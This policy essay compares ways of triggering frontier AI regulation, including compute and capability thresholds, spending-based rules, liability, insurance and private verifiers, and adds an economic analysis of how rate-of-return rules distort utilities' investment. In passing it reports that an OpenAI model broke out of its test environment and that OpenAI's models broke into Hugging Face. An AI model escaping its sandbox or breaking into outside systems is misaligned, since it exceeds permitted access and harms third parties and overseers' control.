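The incentive also depends on whether safeguards count. If the trigger refers to raw ability, a developer gets no credit for checking who its customers are. If it refers to what users can get out of the model, training the model to refuse counts, although someone who downloads the weights may be able to undo that training. The California Legislature tried to address this problem in an early draft of SB 1047, whose test was whether a model could have a "hazardous capability" after allowing for a safety margin and for changes made after training. Under either kind of trigger, developers have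 a reason to run weak tests.

Capability triggers differ most from compute triggers when every model above the compute threshold has the same duties. Under the EU's rule, or the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler propose, evidence of low capability can exempt a model that has crossed the threshold, so developers have some of the same reason to remove a dangerous skill that a capability trigger would give them.

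### Deciding before the model exists

Defenders of compute thresholds object that nobody can test a model until it is trained. By the time the results arrive, someone may have stolen the weights, or the model may have broken out of its test environment, as one of OpenAI's models did.

Forecasting offers a partial answer. During pretraining, a developer tracks the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, and the developer averages this over many tokens. Researchers often convert the average into a figure called perplexity:

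perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among about seven tokens. A loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with no developer crossing a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning.

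Loss has one advantage over compute: it falls when a developer finds better data or a better algorithm, so a company cannot avoid the limit simply by reaching the same capability with fewer operations. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it cannot distinguish skill in virology from skill in cooking. Regulators would also have to make every company measure it on the same text and in the same way, because the figure depends on both.

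The early draft of SB 1047 dealt with timing by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Before training a model, the developer had to take precautions, including being able to shut it down fully. These duties lasted until the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which required the developer to rule out a hazardous capability. Legislators later removed the exemption, which had been the main reward for showing that a model was harmless. California's November 2026 recommendations instead call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

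Someone must still decide which models to test, and on this question the critics of compute thresholds are closer to the defenders than their papers' titles suggest. Cohere recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside or in place of compute, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. The last recommendation makes sense only if compute has a role. The early draft of SB 1047 also combined compute and capability. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations but included models trained with less if their developers could expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute.

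An inexpensive automated test could do some of the filtering instead. Anyone who modified a small model could test it on a set of virology questions before releasing it, and only a high score would lead to a trial with human teams. This would catch the small, specialised models that worried Newsom, which a compute threshold misses. It would not protect a large model from theft during training, so regulators would still need a compute threshold or a forecast of the model's capabilities for that.

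## The cases for company-based rules and for liability

Compute thresholds and capability tests both base regulation on the characteristics of a model. Some lawyers and economists would instead regulate any company that works at the frontier, whatever its latest model can do. Others would let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause.

### Regulating the company

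*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for company-based rules. Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office around the time the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor. Their sample clause would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This includes spending on all work meant to develop or train advanced general-purpose models. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they say legislators could instead count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

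They expect training compute to become harder to count. Someone has to decide whether to count the compute a developer uses when one model writes training data for another, when a run fails halfway and restarts, or when a model keeps learning after its release. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not the other. Companies would also have a reason to prefer whichever answer keeps them just below the threshold.

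Total spending is harder to get around because it includes most of what a developer could substitute for training compute. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, with $700 million going to training compute, $300 million to staff and $200 million to data. It then moves $300 million from compute to better data and more researchers. Its training compute falls by about 40 percent, perhaps with no loss of quality, which could take its models below a compute threshold. The spending test still covers the company because its research spending is still $1.2 billion. To get below a spending threshold, it would have to do less research, which would hurt it more than shifting its budget and might also reduce the risk.

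Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that a model is often the wrong thing to regulate. A company may guard a powerful algorithm badly, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It may also own a model that is good at acting autonomously but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has some. The two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. A company-wide duty can cover all of these risks. A spending trigger also avoids the incentive for weak testing that capability-based triggers create, because a company that spends more than $1 billion has the same legal status whatever its test results.

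### What a spending test would distort

A spending test creates incentives too, most obviously to split the company. A developer could divide its research among several firms that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already deals with this tactic. Courts sometimes treat linked companies as a single employer, and banking regulators consider who controls whom. With so few companies at the frontier, a split would also be easy to notice. A draft federal statute by Ball defines a company's affiliates by direct or indirect control, and California's revenue test already counts affiliates. These rules work less well when one company funds others without controlling them. A large technology company could finance three independent laboratories, each below the threshold, instead of building its own.

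Accounting is a less obvious problem. The same engineers and chips may both improve a model and run it for customers, so a company near $1 billion in research spending can reclassify some of it as operating costs without changing anything it does. A company could also change how it builds its models. Answering customers is not research, so moving computing from training to inference would lower a company's research spending as well as its training compute.

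Legislators would also have to decide whether safety research counts towards the $1 billion threshold. If it does, a company spending $1.02 billion could escape the law by cutting $30 million of safety research. If it doesn't, companies have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

These incentives matter mainly to companies close to the spending threshold. A company that spends $5 billion a year on research would have to cut four-fifths of it to fall below the threshold, and no plausible saving on compliance would justify that. More developers could adjust to a threshold on a single training run, because even the largest company trains models of many sizes.

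Poor coverage is the more serious weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier may one day help many people make biological weapons, and that a rule for large companies would then be inadequate. They admit they don't have a very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and think strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty.

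### Anthropic's proposal and the start-up objection

Legislators can combine a compute threshold with a size test, as California does for its heavier duties. Anthropic wants a federal version. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), proposed a firmer test. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

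David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, has been the proposal's most prominent critic. He had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it seeks rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him blaming the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. After a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a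 hundredth of what the leading models use, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Anthropic answers that its proposals exempt small companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August that the company tries hard to design rules that slow down frontier developers and help their smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Jack Clark, a co-founder, had earlier argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder.

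Anthropic has the stronger argument about the June framework. Many start-ups could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but few have $500 million in revenue or spend $1 billion on research. Sacks's objection would be strong against a bill that used the 10^25 threshold alone. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the leaked draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. A bill that keeps the framework's test of revenue or research spending largely meets the objection.

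Without the yearly review, the size test would still eventually cover many more companies. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, but AI companies grow far faster than prices. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's own revenue rate rose more than sevenfold in under eight months, to $65 billion a year. A start-up that grew as fast would go from $70 million to about $500 million in the same time.

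Incentives also provide a reason for the low compute threshold that Sacks criticizes. The rules cover a developer only if it meets both tests, so it can escape by failing either one. If the compute threshold were 10^26, a company whose usual models take 1.2 × 10^26 operations could escape by training with slightly less compute. At 10^25, it would have to cut its training compute by more than nine-tenths, which would make its products much worse. A low compute threshold paired with a high size test therefore leaves a frontier developer little room to avoid the rules, while the size test exempts small companies.

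Sacks also objects to the duties themselves. He told critics that any federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences, and would handicap the country against China. Changing what triggers the duties wouldn't address that objection. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

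### When liability works better than regulation

Sacks wants the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, without an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. American law more often uses negligence, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

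Liability appeals to people worried about distortion because it doesn't prescribe a method. A developer that expects to pay for harm will choose whatever precaution prevents the most harm for the money, whether that is better data, closer monitoring or a smaller model. It gains nothing by training with 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 unless the smaller model is safer.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when liability is likely to succeed. He compared it with regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability tends to be cheaper to run because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone. The other three factors give mixed results for AI.

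**Knowledge.** Liability works best when the company understands its risks better than a regulator could. An AI developer knows far more than any official about its unreleased models, its training methods and its security. But Shavell's argument also depends on the company knowing how large the risk is, and no developer can say with much confidence how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Some of this knowledge would come from research that benefits every company, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation, for now, may be to help the public and officials find out how large the risks are. Lawsuits reveal this slowly, and only after someone has been harmed.

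**Ability to pay.** A company can't lose more than it owns. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, as Kahn notes, so it could pay for an accident at the $1 billion level in California's law. If a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, though, the company would bear less than a tenth of the loss, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the rest. A start-up worth $50 million would have the same problem with any loss above $50 million, and a small company can release a dangerous model.

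Compulsory insurance helps with harms that are too large for a developer to pay for but small enough for an insurer to cover. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, but it will not promise to pay more than it has. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires plant operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. Together these cover roughly $16 billion. The Act limits the operators' liability beyond that, so the public bears part of the risk.

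When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim and the responsible company were easy to identify. A lawsuit over a biological attack would be much harder to bring. The attacker might have used several models, one of them downloaded and altered, and the developer would argue that the attacker's crime, not the model, caused the deaths. Legislators can reduce some of these obstacles. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms and let the state's Attorney General seek damages if they did not, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on victims.

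Shavell's conditions favor liability for the frequent, moderate harms of AI, where victims can identify a solvent company, and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell expected the best policy for many risks to use both, since each makes up for some of the other's failings. Anthropic also combines them in its framework, which would give developers no immunity under state liability law for complying with federal rules.

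Liability can also change how companies organise themselves. If a large company has $900 billion to lose and a small one has $50 million, the large one has a financial reason to let the small one do the dangerous work. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found signs of this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), which linked growth in the number of small American firms in hazardous industries to the wish to avoid liability. A large AI developer could likewise leave its riskiest products to a thinly funded partner. This would not make harm less likely, and it would reduce the victims' chance of compensation.

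### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil tries to make liability cover the largest harms. He would apply strict liability to the training and release of advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance. For catastrophes too large to insure or pay for, he proposes that courts charge companies for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident shows that a company also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

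Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can pay only a tenth of the damage, so it expects to bear only $10 million. The remaining $90 million falls on the public. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, with $20 million of damage. Weil's approach would set the punitive damages for the smaller accident so that, on average, they make up the missing amount:

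punitive damages = $90 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.8 billion

Suppose the company could take a precaution that costs $30 million and halves both risks. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $11 million under ordinary liability, including $1 million for the smaller accident. The precaution would save it only $5.5 million, so it declines. With the punitive damages, it expects to pay $101 million without the precaution. Taking the precaution would save it $50.5 million, so it does, which is also the right choice for the public.

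The scheme depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. If a model behaves well until it causes one, no court can award damages for the risk beforehand. Weil would also concentrate the damages on accidents if preventing them would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because an award for an unrelated accident would encourage the wrong precautions.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and there is little data on harms this rare. In the example, a jury that believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would award $18 billion. Two juries could differ by that much in good faith, so a developer couldn't predict the award and plan its precautions around it.

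American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 90 times that compensation. Weil's supporters can answer that these damages are not meant as punishment, but judges or legislators would have to accept this argument.

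Another reply is that a developer may release too little if it pays for all the harm its model does while customers and the public keep much of the benefit. A company could decide not to release a model that helps hospitals find software flaws, because it would pay for each misuse and earn only a subscription fee from each success. This objection applies to strict liability in general, and its force depends on how much of the benefit developers fail to capture.

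Ball and Ramakrishnan agree about company-based regulation but differ on whether such regulation should replace liability or make use of it, and each cites a paper of their own on the question. Ball's paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who accept oversight by government-approved private bodies be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

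### Private regulators and California's SB 813

California has begun to build a system of private oversight. According to Governor Newsom, SB 813, which he signed in 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The idea owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of the experts who advised the state on its next steps. She and Anthropic's Jack Clark made the case for it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the staff and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves have too little reason to be strict. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve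 them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The government then checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve them.

Suppose the state wanted fewer cases of models breaking into outside computer systems. One private regulator might make its clients test models on machines with no internet connection, while another might allow a connection but require that every action be monitored. If both sets of clients met the state's target, companies could choose the cheaper method. If one set kept having incidents, its regulator would lose its licence. Officials would not need to know in advance which method was better, and the regulators would have a commercial reason to invent a third method. This works for incidents that happen often enough to count. For a catastrophe that may never happen, the state would have to judge a regulator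 by its methods.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would prevent the shopping, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make oversight cheaper and better. The case for giving up that competition is stronger for more dangerous models.

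Verification rules also have to fit with liability rules. As it stood in the spring of 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, an exchange much like Ball's. Such a defence gives companies a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also removes most of their reason to do more than the verifier requires. If the verifier requires too little, a victim bears the cost. The state's November 2026 recommendations would make independent verification compulsory, so the state would not need to offer companies protection from lawsuits to get them to take part.

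## Why utilities paid a return on capital may build too much

Liability and private oversight leave a company free to choose its own precautions, whereas some rules reward it for using a particular input. Economists studied the effects of such a rule on American utilities, which state regulators allowed to earn a set percentage on their capital. Averch and Johnson (1962) argued in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* that this would lead a company to use more capital than it needed.

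### How regulators set a utility's prices

A second set of power lines down the same street would be wasteful, so an American state usually gives one utility the exclusive right to serve an area. In exchange, a public utility commission decides what the utility may charge. About three quarters of customers buy from investor-owned companies under this system, according to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. Every few years the company opens a rate case, a hearing at which it presents its planned spending. The commission decides which costs are reasonable and sets prices that should recover them. Jamison, in a guide from the University of Florida, gives the basic formula:

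required revenue = (rate base × permitted return) + operating expenses + depreciation + taxes

The rate base is the value of the company's power lines, substations, trucks and other assets. Operating expenses cover what it uses up during the year, such as fuel and most of its labour.

Suppose the rate base is $10 billion and the permitted return is 10 percent. The company may collect $1 billion a year for the lenders and shareholders who financed its assets. If they would have accepted 8 percent, $200 million of this is economic profit.

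The company makes no such profit on operating expenses. If it spends another $1 million on fuel, customers repay $1 million. If it spends $1 million on a substation, customers repay the cost over many years through depreciation. They also pay a return, which in the first year is $100,000, or $20,000 more than investors need. So a manager who could solve a problem with either a new substation or a bigger maintenance crew has a reason to prefer the substation.

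A commission could remove that reason by setting the permitted return equal to the cost of capital, but it doesn't know that cost exactly. Interest on existing debt is on record, but the return shareholders require must be estimated, and utilities and consumer groups submit very different estimates. If the commission sets the return too low, the company can't raise money. Regulators therefore typically set it somewhat above the cost, as the teaching note *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explains.

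### The Averch–Johnson model

Averch and Johnson imagined a monopoly that makes one product with capital, K, and labour, L. Labour can stand for fuel and anything else that the firm pays for as it goes along. A unit of labour costs w, and a dollar of capital costs r a year. Revenue, R, depends on how much of each input the firm uses. The firm wants the largest possible profit:

profit = R − wL − rK

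The regulator limits what the firm may earn, after it has paid for labour, to a fraction s of its capital:

R − wL ≤ sK

The permitted return s is higher than r but lower than what an unregulated monopoly would earn, so the limit makes a difference. To find the firm's best choice, economists take its profit and subtract any earnings above the limit, multiplied by a number λ:

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

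Here λ is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar, so it measures how tightly the limit binds. It is 0 when the limit has no effect. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 1, and McKay (1978) sets out the proof in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*.

At the firm's best choice, a little more of either input would leave this expression unchanged. Let R_L be the revenue from one more unit of labour and R_K the revenue from one more dollar of capital. For labour the condition is (1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w. The firm hires until the last unit of labour brings in exactly what it costs, as an unregulated firm would. For capital the condition is:

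(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs

Dividing both sides by 1 − λ and rearranging gives:

R_K = r − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r)

An unregulated firm would stop adding capital once the last dollar earned only r. The regulated firm adds capital beyond that point because it acts as if capital cost less than it does, while counting labour at its true price.

If r is 8 percent, s is 10 percent and λ is 0.5, then λ/(1 − λ) equals 1, and the firm treats capital as if it cost 8 − 2 = 6 percent. The last dollar of capital brings in 6 cents a year and costs 8, so the firm loses 2 cents on it. But that dollar also raises the firm's permitted earnings by 10 cents, which is 4 cents more than it brings in. With λ at 0.5, the firm can turn half of this spare allowance into profit. This 2-cent gain offsets the 2-cent loss, so the firm adds no more capital.

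The effect on the mix of inputs depends on the technology. Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which output is proportional to K^a × L^b. The cheapest mix is then:

K/L = (a/b) × (w/r)

Replacing 8 percent with 6 percent multiplies this ratio by 8/6, so the firm's ratio of capital to labour is a third too high. The table shows the effect on a utility that would spend equally on capital and labour if it used the cheapest mix (a = b = 0.5). Output is the same in both columns.

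| | Cheapest mix | Mix the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $11.55 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital, at 8% | $800 million | $924 million |
| Yearly cost of labour | $800 million | $693 million |
| Total yearly cost | $1,600 million | $1,617 million |
| Customers' yearly bill, with a 10% return on capital | $1,800 million | $1,848 million |

The firm uses about 15 percent more capital and 13 percent less labour than the cheapest mix would require. This raises its true cost by only 1 percent, because small departures from the cheapest mix add very little to cost. Customers pay $48 million more because of the distorted mix. Even with the cheapest mix, they would have paid $200 million above cost because the permitted return is too generous.

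The model compares the regulated utility's mix of capital and labor with the cheapest mix for producing the same output. It doesn't follow that the utility uses more capital per worker than an unregulated monopoly, because the two would produce different amounts.

Averch and Johnson applied their model to telephone and telegraph companies and found that such a firm may expand into other regulated markets even at a loss. In the example, a new market that returned 7 cents on each dollar of capital would lose the firm a cent per dollar, but would still be worth entering because the firm behaves as if capital cost 6 cents. The firm might drive out rivals or discourage them from entering.

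### Early tests on power plants

In the 1970s economists tried to infer from the records of individual power plants what mix of inputs a utility would have chosen under another rule, since nobody can observe that directly. Capital can replace fuel in these plants because a more expensive plant can get more electricity out of the same coal.

*Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (Courville, 1974) fits a Cobb–Douglas formula to data on steam plants built between 1948 and 1966. If a utility has chosen the cheapest mix of capital and fuel, an extra dollar of capital should add as much electricity as an extra dollar of fuel. The paper concludes that the utilities had used too much capital and calls the effect "strongly confirmed". *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production* (Spann, 1974) uses a more flexible formula to estimate λ itself, and finds it significantly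 different from zero.

Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, tested a less obvious prediction of the model, that costs and capital's share of them rise as the permitted return falls towards the cost of capital. Petersen measured how tight regulation was by how the state valued the rate base, whether it had a statewide commission, and how much shareholders earned. Lower permitted returns were associated with higher costs and a larger capital share.

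McKay reconstructed the data behind all three studies and found serious flaws in each. Courville had measured capital by the total cost of a plant, which mostly reflects its size. A utility can't save fuel by building a bigger plant than it needs, only by building a more efficient one. McKay found that cost per unit of capacity explained almost none of the differences in efficiency. He also tried Courville's equation on 29 plants that were in Texas or belonged to cities or the federal government. Capital appeared to add nothing to output, which would imply enormous overinvestment. But these plants were mostly outside this kind of regulation, so the measure of capital was more likely at fault.

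Taxes offer another explanation for Spann's result. McKay estimated λ at about 0.58 from the reconstructed data, which suggests that the limit was binding. But taxes on profits and property make capital more expensive, which can offset the limit's effect on the mix. McKay found that even with no property tax, the corporate income tax was enough to make the estimate consistent with no distortion.

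Petersen's comparison depended heavily on which fuel the plants burned. Nine of the plants were in states without a statewide commission, and seven of those were gas-burning plants in Texas. Gas plants cost less to build than coal plants, so the "unregulated" group would have looked cheap and light on capital under any rules. Louisiana had a commission and plenty of gas, and its utilities also overwhelmingly chose gas, which weakens the argument that the Texas companies chose it because no regulator was rewarding them for capital.

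McKay then ran his own test of whether utilities had paid for more fuel efficiency than the fuel savings could justify. He found no bias towards capital. This doesn't rule out overbuilding, because he looked at new plants, and a utility with too many plants might run the new ones hard and leave the old ones idle.

Other studies disagreed too. Boyes studied plants from 1957 to 1964 and found no sign that the limit was binding. Baron and Taggart, who paid closer attention to taxes and finance, reported in 1977 that utilities used too little capital. In 1980 Atkinson and Halvorsen found too much capital relative to labour but about the right amount relative to fuel. The last result suggests that any waste was small, because capital and fuel made up most of the cost of electricity. The early studies are too unreliable to establish or refute the effect.

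### Power plants that left the system

Better evidence emerged after the late 1990s, when some states stopped regulating power plants in this way. Utilities there sold their plants or transferred them to unregulated affiliates, and the new owners had to compete to sell electricity. Economists could then compare the same plant before and after the change, and compare it with plants elsewhere that were still regulated the old way.

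Pollution rules offered a good test, because a plant could often comply either by buying equipment or by paying higher running costs. To cut sulphur emissions, for example, a coal plant can install a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas, or burn low-sulphur coal. Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2014) puts the cost of a scrubber at about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal plant. Regulated plants were disproportionately likely to install scrubbers, while deregulated plants more often switched to low-sulphur coal.

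Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, found a similar pattern in a trading programme for smog-causing pollution. Deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned ones to choose the compliance options that needed the most capital. These two findings are the best evidence for the effect in its original form, because the plants faced similar pollution rules but were rewarded differently for investing capital.

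Cicala's main result is that leaving the system cut the price plants paid for coal by 12 percent but made no difference to the price they paid for gas. He matched the plants that had left with others nearby, nearly all within 200 miles, that burned the same type of coal, and followed them from 1990 to 2009. Gas has a public market price, so a commission can see whether a utility is overpaying. This is harder to tell for coal, because contracts are confidential and the right price depends on the mine, the distance and the plant's equipment.

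In a later reply under the same title, Cicala (2021) reported that much of the average came from plants that had been stuck in old, expensive contracts. Both coal and gas plants had cut the prices they paid for fuel by as much as they had been overpaying compared with their neighbours.

This overpayment differs from the distortion in the Averch–Johnson model. A utility that can pass on its costs has little reason to bargain hard over any input, so it wastes money without favoring capital. High costs at regulated companies are therefore weak evidence that they use too much capital.

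Yozwiak (2025), in *Gold-Plate or Glint*, tracked investment from 1990 to 2010 at 800 plants that burned coal, oil or gas, 273 of which left rate-of-return regulation. Independent owners don't have to report what they invest, so she used each plant's generating capacity as a measure of investment. Plants that had left were on average 9.1 percent smaller than they would have been under regulation, a difference of 47 megawatts for a typical plant. She estimates that this avoided about $25 billion of investment, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $9 billion to $41 billion.

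The smaller plants turned fuel into electricity about as efficiently as the regulated ones. They ran for fewer hours, but Yozwiak calculates that the lost sales were probably worth less than the investment saved. The difference in size was also smallest where extra capacity would be used most. Plants that probably ran most of the time were 3.5 percent smaller, compared with 12.4 percent for those that probably ran only at peak demand and 13.5 percent for those in between.

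Her study is strong evidence that regulated utilities built more capacity, but weaker evidence that they replaced fuel or labour with capital, since spare capacity adds to a utility's assets without replacing anything. Yozwiak also cites research by Cicala that comes closer to showing a change in what utilities spend money on. When power plants left the rate base, utilities invested more in transmission and distribution lines, which had stayed in it.

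### What a higher permitted return does

Most American utilities still earn a regulated return on their power lines and pipes. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected four decades of rate cases for the country's major electricity and gas utilities. They compared the return regulators permitted on shareholders' money with several estimates of the return shareholders required. The permitted return was 1 to 5 percentage points higher, depending on the estimate.

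They then compared each utility with itself over time. When the gap between the permitted return and their benchmark for the cost of capital widened by one percentage point, the utility's capital assets grew by 3 to 4 percent. Total operating expenses did not clearly change. This is consistent with the higher return making utilities favour capital, but a commission that wanted more investment might also have raised the return to encourage it. Some of the growth may not be new construction, because a utility can also enlarge its rate base by buying existing assets from another company.

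The central estimate is that the excess return cost customers about $7 billion a year. Most of this was overpayment on assets the utilities would have owned anyway. Without the extra capital, the figure would have been $6.2 billion, so the change in investment added only about $1 billion. The worked example also has a large overpayment and a much smaller cost from the distorted mix of inputs.

### What weakens the effect

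In the 1962 model, the regulator enforces the limit continuously and counts all the capital that the firm buys. Real commissions do neither.

A utility's prices stay fixed between rate cases. If it finds a way to save $1 million a year and the next hearing is three years away, it keeps $3 million, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest mix of inputs. Price caps use this incentive deliberately by fixing prices for several years. The incentive is weaker when the utility can choose how long to wait between cases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the time between cases grew when the existing return favoured the company and shrank when it did not. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, many states also weakened the incentive to save fuel by letting utilities pass fuel costs on to customers automatically.

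Delay matters most when costs are falling. A utility that doesn't need to raise its prices can avoid a hearing and earn more than the permitted return in the meantime. When costs rise, it has to return to the commission to raise prices, and the limit applies again. Yozwiak found that regulated utilities expanded their plants under the conditions where overbuilding is, in theory, most likely, and she suggests the risk may be lower when average costs are falling.

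A commission can also refuse to let a utility charge customers for a wasteful project. Suppose a utility is considering a useless $100 million project. If the commission accepts it, the company collects $10 million a year and pays its investors $8 million, a gain of $2 million. If the commission rejects it, the company still owes its investors $8 million a year and collects nothing. A one-in-five chance of rejection therefore removes the expected gain, even before counting the lost depreciation payments. The threat of rejection deters waste only if the commission can recognise it, which is easier for a useless substation than for a plant that is slightly more efficient than its extra cost justifies.

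In the model, lowering the permitted return toward the true cost of capital makes the bias worse, because the firm needs more capital to justify keeping its monopoly profits. If it may earn 2 cents more than the cost on each dollar of capital, it needs $5 billion of capital to justify a profit of $100 million. If it may earn only 1 cent more, it needs $10 billion. When the permitted return exactly equals the cost, the firm makes no profit whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose any particular mix of inputs, including the cheapest.

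Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities owned more capital when the permitted return was further above their benchmark, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. A likely reason is that a real utility has to persuade a commission to accept its projects. Approval of a $1 billion project is worth $20 million a year to shareholders if the margin is 2 percentage points but $2 million if it is 0.2 points, so a smaller margin gives the company much less reason to argue for a doubtful project. A return close to the true cost probably weakens the effect where commissions examine investments carefully, but it would not do so for a firm that could buy whatever it liked.

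### Rewarding or burdening an input

When a rule changes the price of one input, the effect on a firm's mix of inputs depends on how easily the firm can replace one input with another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The Cobb–Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so an apparent fall in the cost of capital from 8 to 6 percent raises the ratio of capital to labour by 33 percent. The same fall would raise the ratio by 15 percent if the elasticity were 0.5, and by 78 percent if it were 2. If the firm had to use its inputs in fixed proportions, the mix would not change.

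The direction of the bias depends on whether the rule rewards or burdens the input. A property tax of 2 percent a year would raise the cost of capital from 8 to 10 percent, and the Cobb–Douglas firm would then use a fifth less capital per unit of labour. Utilities faced both a reward and a burden. McKay cites figures showing that they paid average property taxes of 1.3 percent of their assets, against 1.0 percent for industry in general, and shows that a suitable tax could in principle cancel the bias towards capital. A compute threshold burdens training compute, so any bias it causes should be towards using too little.

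## How a compute threshold changes a developer's cheapest choice

An AI developer takes on duties when its training compute crosses a threshold, so the threshold can push it towards using too little compute and too much of whatever can replace it. A utility, by contrast, can earn more by using more capital. The analogy still partly holds, because both companies can reach the same result with different mixes of inputs, and a regulator can't easily see which mix would have been cheapest.

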